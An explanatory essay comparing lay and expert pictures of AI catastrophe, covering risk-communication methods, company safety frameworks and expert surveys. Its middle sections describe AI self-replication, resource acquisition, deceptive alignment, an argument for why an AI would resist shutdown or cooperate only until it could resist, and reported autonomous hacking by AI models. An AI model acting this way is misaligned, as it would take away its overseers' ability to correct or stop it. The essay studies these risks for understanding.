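# How the public and experts picture AI catastrophe, and where the two accounts differ

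## What a pathway to AI catastrophe is, and how lay and expert accounts are compared

An AI catastrophe is very large harm that an artificial intelligence system causes or helps people to cause. Scientists, AI companies and governments have written many accounts of how one might happen, and pollsters have asked the public for theirs. The two are hard to compare because an expert account can be forty pages long and a survey answer only five words, and because the two groups were often answering different questions.

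The public and experts may not have the same amount of harm in mind. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, counts a risk as catastrophic if it threatens widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global social and political order. Three million deaths would be under 0.04 percent of the people now alive, and extinction, the death of all humans, is far harder to bring about. Chin also uses the term "existential risk" for a threat to humanity's long-term potential, which includes futures where people survive in a permanently diminished state. So a person who tells a pollster that AI catastrophe is likely may not mean that AI will kill everyone, and a pathway that could plausibly kill millions may have no plausible way of killing everyone. Researchers set the threshold separately for each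 study, so the reader has to check it each time.

### The four parts of a pathway

A pathway is a causal chain from an AI system to large-scale harm. It has an actor (a person, a state, an AI system), a reason (malice, error, a goal that conflicts with human interests), a means and a harm. Chin divides the chain slightly differently, into hazard, event and consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin also records whether anyone intended the harm and whether humans, AI or both caused it.

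Take two short answers that a survey respondent might give.

| | "AI launches nuclear missiles" | "AI helps someone start a pandemic" |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | An AI system | A person or group, with AI as a tool |
| Reason | Not stated: perhaps a false alarm, perhaps a goal of its own | Probably malice |
| Means | Nuclear weapons, and some route to launching them | A pathogen, and AI help in making or using it |
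| Harm | Mass death | Mass death |

Intentional misuse of AI and a false alarm from an automated warning system can both end in mass death, so a survey that recorded only the outcome would count them as the same. But almost nothing that prevents one would prevent the other. Chin lists measures against intentional misuse, such as checking who the customers are, detecting malicious use and securing the model against theft. None of these would stop an automated warning system from mistaking a flock of birds for an attack.

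The blank in the "reason" row also matters because "AI launches nuclear missiles" could describe a malfunction or a machine with hostile aims, which are different pathways with different remedies. A researcher who sorts such answers into categories has to leave the reason open or guess at it, and guessing will attribute beliefs to the public that nobody expressed.

Some disasters have no actor behind them and result from the interaction of many parts that each work as intended. Chin therefore avoids the phrase "threat modeling", which implies that somebody is doing the threatening. AI safety researchers often use "threat model" more loosely, for any explicit account of who or what causes harm, by what means, and what would have to be true for the harm to occur. A one-line survey answer is too short to include those conditions, and experts do not always state them either. Chin complains that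 prominent warnings of extinction from AI mostly stay vague and omit the concrete steps that would lead from today's systems to disaster.

### The mental models approach

The best-developed method for comparing lay and expert accounts predates the current worry about AI. M. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed it at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1990s for hazards such as household radon and power lines. A mental model, in their sense, is the set of beliefs a person uses to reason about how something works and how it could go wrong. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) begin *Our Mental Models Approach* by criticizing ordinary practice, in which communicators ask technical experts what people should be told, pass the draft around the office for approval, and blame the audience when the message fails.

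The four researchers described the method in the book *Risk Communication* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues). Accounts of the method number its steps differently, and the steps below follow the book's order.

1. **An expert diagram of causes.** The researchers pool what specialists know into an "influence diagram", a chart of factors joined by arrows. An arrow from one factor to another means that knowing the first should change what you predict about the second.
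2. **Open interviews.** The radon interviews began with the request "Tell me what you know about radon and any risks it poses." After that the interviewer plays back what the person has already said and asks for more, and only later prompts for topics on the diagram.
3. **A confirmatory questionnaire.** A larger sample marks statements as true, maybe true, maybe false or false, or answers "don't know". Many of the statements come straight from the interviews, mistakes included.
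4. **A draft message.** It covers what people need for the decisions they face and do not already know.
5. **A test.** Members of the audience read the draft aloud and say what they make of it, and the writers revise.

The interviews are difficult to do well. Morgan (1997), in *Public Perception, Understanding, and Values*, recalls sending out engineering students with tape recorders. The transcripts showed that the interviewees soon realized they were talking to an expert and began asking the questions themselves. The team then hired a public health nurse and trained her to supply no information. By Morgan's account, about twenty interviews are enough because few new ideas turn up after that, but twenty are too few to show how common an idea is. One man said that radiation leaks out of nuclear plants, travels along the power lines and drips onto people. The researchers thought they had a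 serious problem until later studies showed that hardly anyone shared this view.

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps from the soil into houses and can cause lung cancer. Bostrom (1994), in *Risk Perception, Communication, and Management*, reports what interviewees volunteered about its effects: 63 percent mentioned cancer but only 21 percent lung cancer, while 58 percent believed that radon affects plants and 29 percent that it causes breast cancer. These percentages are all consistent with a sample of 24 people, which would show the range of ideas people hold but be too small to estimate reliably how common each one is in the general population.

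The harmful misconception was that radon contaminates a home permanently, which about a third of Americans believed, according to Morgan. This was a reasonable guess for people who had heard about long-lived nuclear waste and lingering pesticides but had not been told that radon's decay products are short-lived. The first brochure from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) urged householders to test. But householders who thought nothing could be done about a bad result, and who might one day want to sell the house, had a good reason not to find out. Morgan offers this as a likely inference, not something the team measured, but the advice clearly did not fit the belief.

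Atman, Bostrom and colleagues (1994), in *Designing Risk Communications*, used the method to write two radon brochures. They found that the brochures carried roughly the same facts as the EPA's but did better on other criteria of content, structure and organization. In that evaluation, the brochures' own designers judged the text. The case for testing messages on readers is much stronger. The Chemical Manufacturers Association once commissioned three leading specialists to advise plant managers on comparing risks, and they supplied fourteen sample passages, graded from very acceptable to very unacceptable. Bostrom reports that when researchers showed the passages to four different groups of people, the specialists' grades had no correlation with the readers'.

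### Three kinds of gap

Once a researcher has both accounts, any difference between them falls under one of three headings, and each needs its own evidence.

A *missing pathway* is one that appears in expert accounts but that lay people rarely mention. To show one, a researcher needs an expert source that describes the pathway and a set of open-ended answers in which it seldom comes up. Those answers don't show why respondents left it out. Some will never have thought of it, some will have dismissed it as far-fetched, and some will have given only their first idea. The radon interviewers could prompt people directly, and even then half of their interviewees left out ways of reducing radon. A fifth named none in the interview or in a later exercise with photographs. A survey with a single text box can't follow up in this way. It needs a second question that describes the pathway and asks how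 likely it is, to separate people who have not heard of a danger from people who do not believe in it.

An *extra pathway* is one that lay people mention but expert accounts leave out or rank low. For example, about a fifth of the radon interviewees said that the gas comes from garbage. The researcher must show that such an idea is common, to avoid correcting a belief that only one person holds. The researcher also needs some sign that experts considered the idea and rejected it, because its absence from a document is only weak evidence that they did.

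A *difference in weight* is a pathway that both groups recognise but judge differently in likelihood or severity. Radon is the standard case. In 1987, EPA experts ranked it and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of 31 environmental problems, while Bostrom reports that the public put radon at or near the bottom of 25 in Roper polls. But the two lists differed, and an item's rank depends on what else is on the list. Good evidence of a difference in weight requires both groups to rate the same scenario on the same scale. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) did this for AI in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, with 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 short scenarios. Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any single one.

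### Open questions and closed lists

The same people can appear to fear different things depending on whether a survey supplies the answers. Morgan's example is a Roper survey, commissioned by the EPA, that gave respondents a long list of alarming items and asked how serious each one was. The public's fears seemed to centre on hazardous waste sites. This disagreed with the EPA's own ranking, and an EPA official attributed the difference to the public's lack of information.

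A later survey gave people seven minutes to write down every risk they could think of. In the pilot, they listed losing their jobs, failing love affairs, children failing at school and eternal damnation, so the researchers narrowed the question to health, safety and the environment. This time 44 percent mentioned environmental risks, but they named traditional pollutants more often than exotic ones, and everybody worried about AIDS. Morgan fairly concludes that the two surveys gave very different pictures of public concern. But the later survey's revised instructions mentioned the environment, which must have prompted some of the 44 percent to mention it too.

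Respondents answer an open question in their own words, so their answers show what comes to mind. With a closed list, they rate or choose among supplied options, which shows what they accept once told. Brauner and colleagues, for example, supplied the scenario "AI considers humans as a threat". A respondent who marks it as likely finds the idea believable, but may or may not have thought of it unprompted. A closed list therefore cannot reveal that a pathway is missing from people's own thinking, because the list itself mentions the pathway. Open answers are equally poor at showing how likely people think a pathway is. The pathway people mention most may be the one they saw in a film, and a person who writes "nuclear war" may still think it very unlikely.

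### Which experts, and what their account is good for

"Expert" always needs a qualifier, because different kinds of experts answer different questions. In surveys, machine-learning researchers usually estimate when AI will reach some level of ability and how likely a very bad outcome is. Risk specialists draw up lists and taxonomies. Biosecurity and cyber specialists judge whether an attacker could carry out a particular attack, and forecasters put probabilities on events by a certain date. A virologist who doubts that a chatbot would help a terrorist much isn't giving a view on whether humans will lose control of AI. Even on the same question, experts' answers can vary with their field and employer. Bostrom, in *Risk Perceptions*, cites a study in which life scientists judged nuclear power and radioactive waste riskier than other scientists did, and university scientists saw more risk than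 those working as business consultants.

Experts can also agree on every fact and still disagree about the risk. Bostrom points out that some judge a risk by its worst possible outcome and others by its expected loss. Suppose, hypothetically, that one pathway has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people and another has a 1 in 10 chance of killing 20 million. The expected losses are 800,000 and 2 million deaths. An expert who looks at the worst case ranks the extinction pathway first, while one who compares expected losses ranks it second. Neither expert is mistaken, and neither is a member of the public who agrees with one of them.

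The expert account therefore serves as a point of comparison, not as a standard of correctness. In their 2023 article *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Kara Morgan and Fischhoff describe how researchers add to the expert diagram when interviews turn up something it lacks. In Kenya, for example, food-safety experts could not see why poultry farmers refused a disinfectant dip for carcasses. Interviews revealed a reason missing from the experts' model, which was that consumers feared the chemical and did not want to buy dipped birds.

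Radon was a favorable case for the experts because physicists can measure its half-life, which shows that a householder who thinks the contamination is permanent is wrong. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so no such measurement can settle who is right about one. Bostrom warns that even for ordinary hazards it is not always easy to tell a misconception from a disagreement. She also grants that specialists who know the mechanisms usually predict much better than people who do not. Specialists therefore deserve the benefit of the doubt on what a pathogen or a launch system can physically do. They deserve much less of it on how likely the whole chain of events is, and they have no special standing on which harms matter most.

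## The pathways in expert documents

The closest thing to an official expert account of AI risk is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of a report that governments asked for at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England. More than 100 experts worked on this edition, including nominees from over 30 countries. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI (systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task) into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers scams and other criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability and loss of control, where AI systems act outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI, and the report has sections on two of them, damage to the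 labor market and to people's ability to make their own decisions.

Many of these risks are far from catastrophic. Under this scheme, a chatbot inventing a legal citation and an AI system permanently escaping human control are both malfunctions. The report has no section on nuclear war, but that doesn't show that Bengio and colleagues considered a nuclear pathway and rejected it. They covered only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and for this edition they dropped bias, privacy and copyright, which the first edition had covered.

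In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) gathered all the risks they could find into a database, which holds 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. The project sorts them once by cause (how, when and why a risk occurs) and once by subject, into seven domains and 24 subdomains (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*). A blog post, *1,725 Ways AI Could Go Wrong*, lists the domains as discriminatory or toxic output; breaches of privacy and security; false information; deliberate misuse; the way people interact with AI; damage to the economy, society and the environment; and the safety of the AI systems themselves.

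The 1,725 risks in the repository are entries from other people's lists, and Slattery and colleagues point out that researchers often use different words for identical concerns. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that one update in December 2025 added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories. An increase like this doesn't necessarily mean that AI has become more dangerous. An entry is good evidence that somebody has written about a risk, but it isn't evidence of how likely the risk is.

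AI developers keep much shorter lists, since each entry is something to test for and guard against. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems (those whose goals conflict with what people intended) in positions where they could do serious damage, and one concerns AI that automates research.

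| Category | Bengio and colleagues | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Own section | Tracked Category | Two thresholds |
| Cyberattack | Own section | Tracked Category | No threshold |
| Manipulation | Own section | Outside the framework since 2025 | No threshold |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Part of the discussion of loss of control | Tracked Category | Threshold |
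| Misalignment and loss of control | Own section | Related Research Categories | Threshold |
| Autonomous replication | One ability that could contribute to loss of control | Research Category | No threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No section | Research Category | No threshold |
| Jobs and human autonomy | Two sections | No category | No threshold |

Only biological weapons have a full entry in every column. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, also covered them, along with autonomy, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. Anthropic sets no threshold for cyberattacks, but it describes its policy as covering the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, and it deals with other concerns elsewhere, such as in its rules for users.

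An omission can also reflect how a company chooses what to track. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Under these criteria, a danger can stay off the main list because nobody knows how to measure it.

Companies have changed their treatment of persuasion more than that of any other risk. OpenAI stopped evaluating models for it under the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, when its recent models had already reached "medium" risk on that measure, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Five months later, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its own framework, as Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported. In May 2026, OpenAI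 published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. Its categories include harmful manipulation. The difference between OpenAI's two documents probably reflects their different purposes, rather than its specialists changing their minds twice about whether AI can manipulate people.

### Cyber intrusion into infrastructure

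The attacker in this pathway is usually a criminal group or a state using AI, although an AI system could also act by itself. The attacker looks for a target, finds a weakness in its software, prepares code to exploit it, gets in, and keeps access long enough to steal data or destroy something. AI already helps with several of these steps and is particularly good at finding weaknesses. In one US government competition, an AI system found 77 percent of the flaws that the organizers had planted in real software.

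For a long time, the hardest part of a cyberattack for AI was linking the steps together. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in December 2025, describe AI systems that issued irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation and could not recover from simple errors, so people had to step in. In November 2025, one developer reported an intrusion in which AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and humans made only the critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish. That finding is out of date, since Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, describes an autonomous hack of another company by OpenAI models in July 2026.

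An intrusion still has to do physical damage before it can kill many people. A long power failure over a large area could do so, because hospitals, water treatment and food supply all need electricity, but the attacker would have to keep the grid down while engineers worked to restore it. Bengio and colleagues name energy grids among the critical systems where a failure of control would matter most. Yet the evidence they have gathered on cyberattacks is mostly about theft, ransomware and finding flaws. It supports the claim that AI makes breaking in easier, but has little bearing on how many people would die afterwards. Defenders can use the same tools to find and repair flaws first, and Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

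### Biological uplift

Biological uplift is how much AI adds to a person's ability to make or use a biological weapon, beyond what they could get from other sources such as the internet. In this pathway, a person or group that wants to cause mass death uses AI for advice. They have to choose a pathogen, obtain or make it, produce enough of it in a usable form, and release it.

Many specialists think the practical work is the hardest part. Bengio and colleagues cite experts who argue that novices would still struggle to get equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures. Someone with correct instructions can still fail, because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually learn at the bench. Experts disagree about how much of that skill AI can supply. In one test, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of domain experts at troubleshooting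 virology protocols. This suggests that AI can supply some of it, though troubleshooting an experiment on paper is easier than carrying one out successfully.

Anthropic divides this pathway by actor, and the hardest step differs for each. The lower threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who use AI to make or obtain known weapons. The higher one concerns a well-resourced team, with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs, that wants to develop new ones. Such a team already has laboratory skills, but Anthropic assumes it lacks one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. A model reaches the threshold if it could take that specialist's place. A trial that found chatbots hardly help beginners would therefore not be evidence against the second danger.

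A biological attack has a shorter route to mass harm than a cyberattack because a contagious pathogen keeps spreading without the attacker's help. Anthropic sets the higher threshold at weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. An outbreak's spread would depend on the pathogen and the response. Bengio and colleagues discuss several ways to prevent or contain an outbreak, including checks by companies that make synthetic DNA, better disease surveillance and broad-spectrum antiviral drugs. These measures would work whichever AI model the attacker had used.

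Direct evidence is scarce because researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon. Instead, they measure how much AI helps with harmless tasks that resemble parts of the work. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they *could not rule out* that the models would help novices. That is a much weaker claim than having found that they would, and the difference is easily lost in news reports.

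### Autonomous replication

Autonomous replication means an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running without human help. The system normally initiates this itself, though a person could also instruct it to. It has to gain access to its own weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run. It then has to move them out of its developer's reach, find computers powerful enough to run them, and pay for those computers or break into them. Then it has to keep the copy running while people try to shut it down.

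Copying a file is easy for a computer, and in at least one laboratory study a model copied to a new server what researchers had presented as its own weights. It is harder for a model to get and keep somewhere to run. Bengio and colleagues reported that models could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies require before renting out computing power. On the evidence available at the end of 2025, models also could not operate by themselves for as long as this pathway would probably require.

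Even completely successful replication would, by itself, hurt very few people. A copy sitting idle on a rented server harms only whoever pays the bill. Replication matters because it removes the simplest remedy for a dangerous system, switching it off. The harm has to come from something else, such as a cyberattack by the copies.

The companies have changed how they treat replication as they have revised their frameworks. In April 2025 Axios reported that OpenAI was adding a category for models that could self-replicate, which was accurate but could mislead. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* places "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" among its Research Categories, which cover possible sources of severe harm that do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. OpenAI was still developing threat models and tests for these categories. Its separate governance document of May 2026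 has a loss-of-control category for models that people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down, which would include a model that had copied itself out of reach. The classification may not last, because OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

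An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had a threshold for replication. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses how the company's tests related to that threshold. The July 2026 policy has no such threshold. Its nearest equivalent is the threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, which reflects Anthropic's worry about sabotage from the inside. A system that an AI company relies on heavily might interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence about whether they are safe, and it would not need to escape to do so.

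In Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, replication fit most naturally under the autonomy domain. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* summarizes the February 2025 version as covering misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a system hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. The April 2026 version merged the misalignment domain with the one for machine-learning research, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. It also added another kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, in certain domains, according to a later addition to the company's announcement of the previous version (Google DeepMind, 2025). These headings alone do not show whether DeepMind still has a separate threshold for replication. Under the OpenAI and Anthropic framework versions described here, a model that could replicate but do nothing else of concern would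 not cross a tracked threshold.

### Resource acquisition

Experts worry about AI systems acquiring resources, meaning money, computing power, access or influence beyond what their tasks require. In this pathway, a system with some goal works out that more resources would help. It earns them, persuades someone to hand them over, or breaks in and takes them, then uses them to gain more. If this went on for long enough, people could lose the means to stop it.

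Resource acquisition is less prominent in the taxonomies than replication. Bengio and colleagues list seven abilities relevant to loss of control, including deception, persuasion, replication and evading oversight. They don't list resource acquisition, though a system would use most of the seven to acquire resources. They see the main difficulty for a system as combining such abilities over a long time in the real world, while people try to intervene. A system that has made a few thousand dollars is a nuisance, and to become a greater threat it would have to keep gaining resources while banks, companies and governments tried to cut it off.

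People might make this easier for the AI, though. Bengio and colleagues stress that the danger depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access from them, and what its owners have authorized it to do. An agent with a budget and a cloud-computing account has far more opportunity to gather computing power than a customer-service chatbot, and firms that expect an advantage from early adoption have a motive to give such agents both.

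The usual explanation for why a system would try to acquire things it had not been told to acquire is that they would help it achieve its goal, whether or not it felt greed or hatred. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and gather resources unless their designers took steps to counteract this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (not Ann Bostrom of the radon studies) developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Researchers now call it instrumental convergence, because many different final goals converge on the same useful means.

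To illustrate the argument, suppose a system is trying to prove a theorem and will succeed half the time if nobody interrupts it. There is a 10 percent chance that someone switches it off first, so its overall chance of success is 45 percent. If it could remove that risk without hurting its work on the proof, its chance would rise to 50 percent, so it has a reason to prevent the shutdown. If doubling its computing power would then raise the chance to 60 percent, it also has a reason to acquire more computing power. The same calculation applies if the goal is curing a disease or selling shoes, because it doesn't depend on what the goal is.

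The same numbers show when a system would have no reason to resist shutdown. If a failed attempt to avoid shutdown leads to certain shutdown, the attempt is worthwhile only if it works more than nine times in ten. A system that expected people to catch it would do better to cooperate, whatever its goal. This is one reason some researchers are not much reassured when weak systems behave well. By this argument, a weak system would cooperate whether it was safe or waiting until it could resist successfully, so its cooperation does not help to tell which it is.

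Critics object that the argument describes a kind of machine that nobody may ever build. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun pointed out that humans and other animals owe their drive to survive and dominate to evolution, and that AI has no such history. This does not rebut the argument, because the system in the example has no survival instinct and only calculates that it cannot finish the proof once it is off. A stronger objection is that the calculation assumes a system that plans far ahead, pursues one outcome and takes whatever action scores highest. Today's language models learned to predict text and follow instructions, and training may have left them with habits, such as stopping when told to, that don't depend on such a calculation. And a claim about most *possible* goals need not hold for the few goals that developers would choose to train.

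Defenders of the argument reply that developers are working hard to build systems that plan ahead, because those are the useful ones. According to Bengio and colleagues, the length of task that AI agents can complete alone doubled about every seven months from 2019. Developers also don't fully control which goals a system learns. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one in training but not in new circumstances.

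The coin experiment shows that training can instill the wrong goal, but it provides no evidence about a desire for resources. Still, the reply seems good enough to preserve a conditional version of the argument. If a system plans well over long periods and cares enough about some distant result, it has a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown, and other things it cares about would have to outweigh that reason. The argument cannot show how likely developers are to build such a system. Bengio and colleagues treat loss of control as requiring sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a setting that allows it, and instrumental convergence concerns only the propensity.

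### Intermediate steps and endings

Replication and resource acquisition are intermediate steps in a chain of events that leads to harm. Acquiring resources is not harmful in itself, since companies buy computers and people save money every day. Of the four parts of a pathway, a survey answer that read "AI copies itself onto other computers" would state the actor and some of the means, but not the harm.

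This may help explain why lay answers, which tend to name endings such as war or a pandemic, leave these steps out. Someone who writes "AI takes over" may have pictured, without saying so, a system that copies itself and amasses money. Asking people how AI might cause extinction also encourages them to name the direct cause of death. If few respondents mention replication, that is weaker evidence that they haven't thought of it than if few mention engineered pandemics, because an engineered pandemic is a complete answer to the question.

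### Losing influence without an attack

In one expert pathway, people come to rely on AI for so many decisions and other important functions that human control wears away, without any AI system attacking or defying anyone. Bengio and colleagues call this *passive* loss of control. Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out the fullest version in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and take part. If AI could do most of this more cheaply, institutions would lose one of their main reasons to consider what people want.

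The actors are ordinary firms, officials and customers. A firm hands some decisions to AI because it is faster, and its competitors do the same to keep up. Staff get less practice at the work and become worse at spotting mistakes. After some years, the firm could take the decisions back only at great expense, and the same has happened in government offices, banks and newsrooms. Nobody had to overcome a technical obstacle like those that might stop a bioterrorist. The doubtful step is social, because people might notice what was happening and reverse it. Competition is central to this account because a firm or country whose rivals all use AI may find it much harder to stop using it than an individual user would.

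Some evidence supports the early links. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumors without AI was about 6 percent lower after several months of working with it. They also cite an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. They report an estimate that AI could affect tasks in about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies, though early studies had found no effect on overall employment. None of this comes close to showing that humanity could lose its influence over its own institutions, and clinicians who are out of practice can practice again. Bengio and colleagues call it highly speculative that such individual effects might add up to broader disruption of society.

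Gradual loss of influence could leave people alive and comfortable but deciding nothing important. It could also leave them without support, if institutions that no longer needed people stopped providing for them. Either outcome could count as an existential risk in Chin's sense, which includes permanently diminished futures, though only the second might meet a threshold of several million deaths. Developers' frameworks are poorly suited to detecting this pathway because their thresholds mostly concern what a particular model can do, while the loss would result from millions of ordinary uses of models that each passed their tests. Somebody who tells a pollster that people will become too dependent on AI may be describing this pathway, but a researcher looking for mentions of weapons and rogue machines could easily classify the answer as a milder concern.

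## What surveys of AI experts find, and which experts were asked

Every AI company's safety framework can include a danger that few experts think is likely. Surveys show how much support a pathway to catastrophe has among experts, but the results depend heavily on the question and on who is asked. One panel of risk specialists gave most kinds of AI risk at least a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. When another team asked thousands of AI researchers what worried them most, about one in thirty mentioned an existential threat.

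### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 people from 37 countries who study or manage the harms of AI. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their ratings. There were three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Each person rated only the subjects they claimed to know among the 24 subdomains of the AI risk repository, so 163 experts rated the lack of transparency in AI systems and only 34 rated environmental harm.

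For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The severity scale gave examples for ten areas of harm, including infrastructure, privacy and democracy.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
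| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

The experts did this twice. In the "business as usual" scenario, companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make cost-effective efforts, which the researchers deliberately left vague. These were the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

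| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with abilities such as deception, hacking, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse, the system's own goals or an accident. It overlaps with the category for weapons and cyberattacks, and Saeri and colleagues accept that an AI-designed bioweapon could belong in both. The order of the five means very little, because their average severities differ by at most 0.05 of a point and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 21.5 percent figure runs from 16.9 to 26.4 percent.

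The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. It did not estimate the chance that at least one of them would do so. That chance would be 85 percent if the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, but they can't be assumed to be independent, because the categories overlap and one disaster could bring on another.

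With mitigations, the average severity of every risk fell, but five risks still had a chance of catastrophe above 10 percent. The chance was 12 percent for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, which includes the energy use of data centers. It was 11 percent for inequality and unemployment and for power centralization. For AI systems pursuing goals of their own, the category closest to a rogue AI, it dropped from about 17 percent to 9, below unemployment and environmental harm. This ranking is much less odd given how the study defined catastrophe than it would be if the word meant mass death.

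### A million deaths or a hundred billion dollars

An outcome counted as catastrophic if it reached the top level in any area of harm, such as more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. These are very different amounts of harm. US government agencies commonly value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million. At that rate, $100 billion is equivalent to fewer than 10,000 deaths, which is under 1 percent of the million-death threshold. Mass unemployment could easily cause $100 billion in losses without any deaths.

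The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. Some panelists still thought the new threshold was easy to reach. One wrote that AI financial scams already exceed "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", apparently having spread the $100 billion over five years.

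The 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities is a ceiling on the panel's average estimate for a million deaths by that route, because the chance that at least one of several things happens can't be lower than the chance of any one of them. The actual estimate could be far lower. An expert who sees a 20 percent chance of $100 billion in losses, and a 1 percent chance of a million deaths that would also bring such losses, would answer 20 percent. A colleague who sees a 20 percent chance of the deaths and losses together, and no chance of either alone, would give the same answer.

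Averaging also hides how much the experts disagreed. A panel average of 20 percent could mean that everyone said 20, or that a fifth of the panel said 100 and the rest said zero. The actual spread is presumably somewhere in between, though Saeri and colleagues report that the experts diverged sharply on how likely the catastrophic level was. They also compare their figures with forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths, where estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent. Different people made those forecasts, so the threshold can't explain the whole difference, but it must explain a good part of it.

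The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study for general readers, gives the 18-of-24 figure near the top and defines catastrophe further down. A reader who stops early will miss these qualifications and probably picture the deaths. The study is good evidence that risk specialists expect serious harm from many sources, but it is weak evidence about how many people they expect AI to kill and has almost no bearing on extinction.

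### Researchers asked an open question

Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries a single open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the team read 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand into 50 categories, and that an answer could go into more than one category.

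The most common worry was malicious use, meaning deliberate harm (10.6 percent), followed by incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and jobs (7.1 percent). Existential risk was at 3.4 percent, below the public's poor understanding of AI (5.4 percent) and hype (5.1 percent). That share was about the same in universities and in industry.

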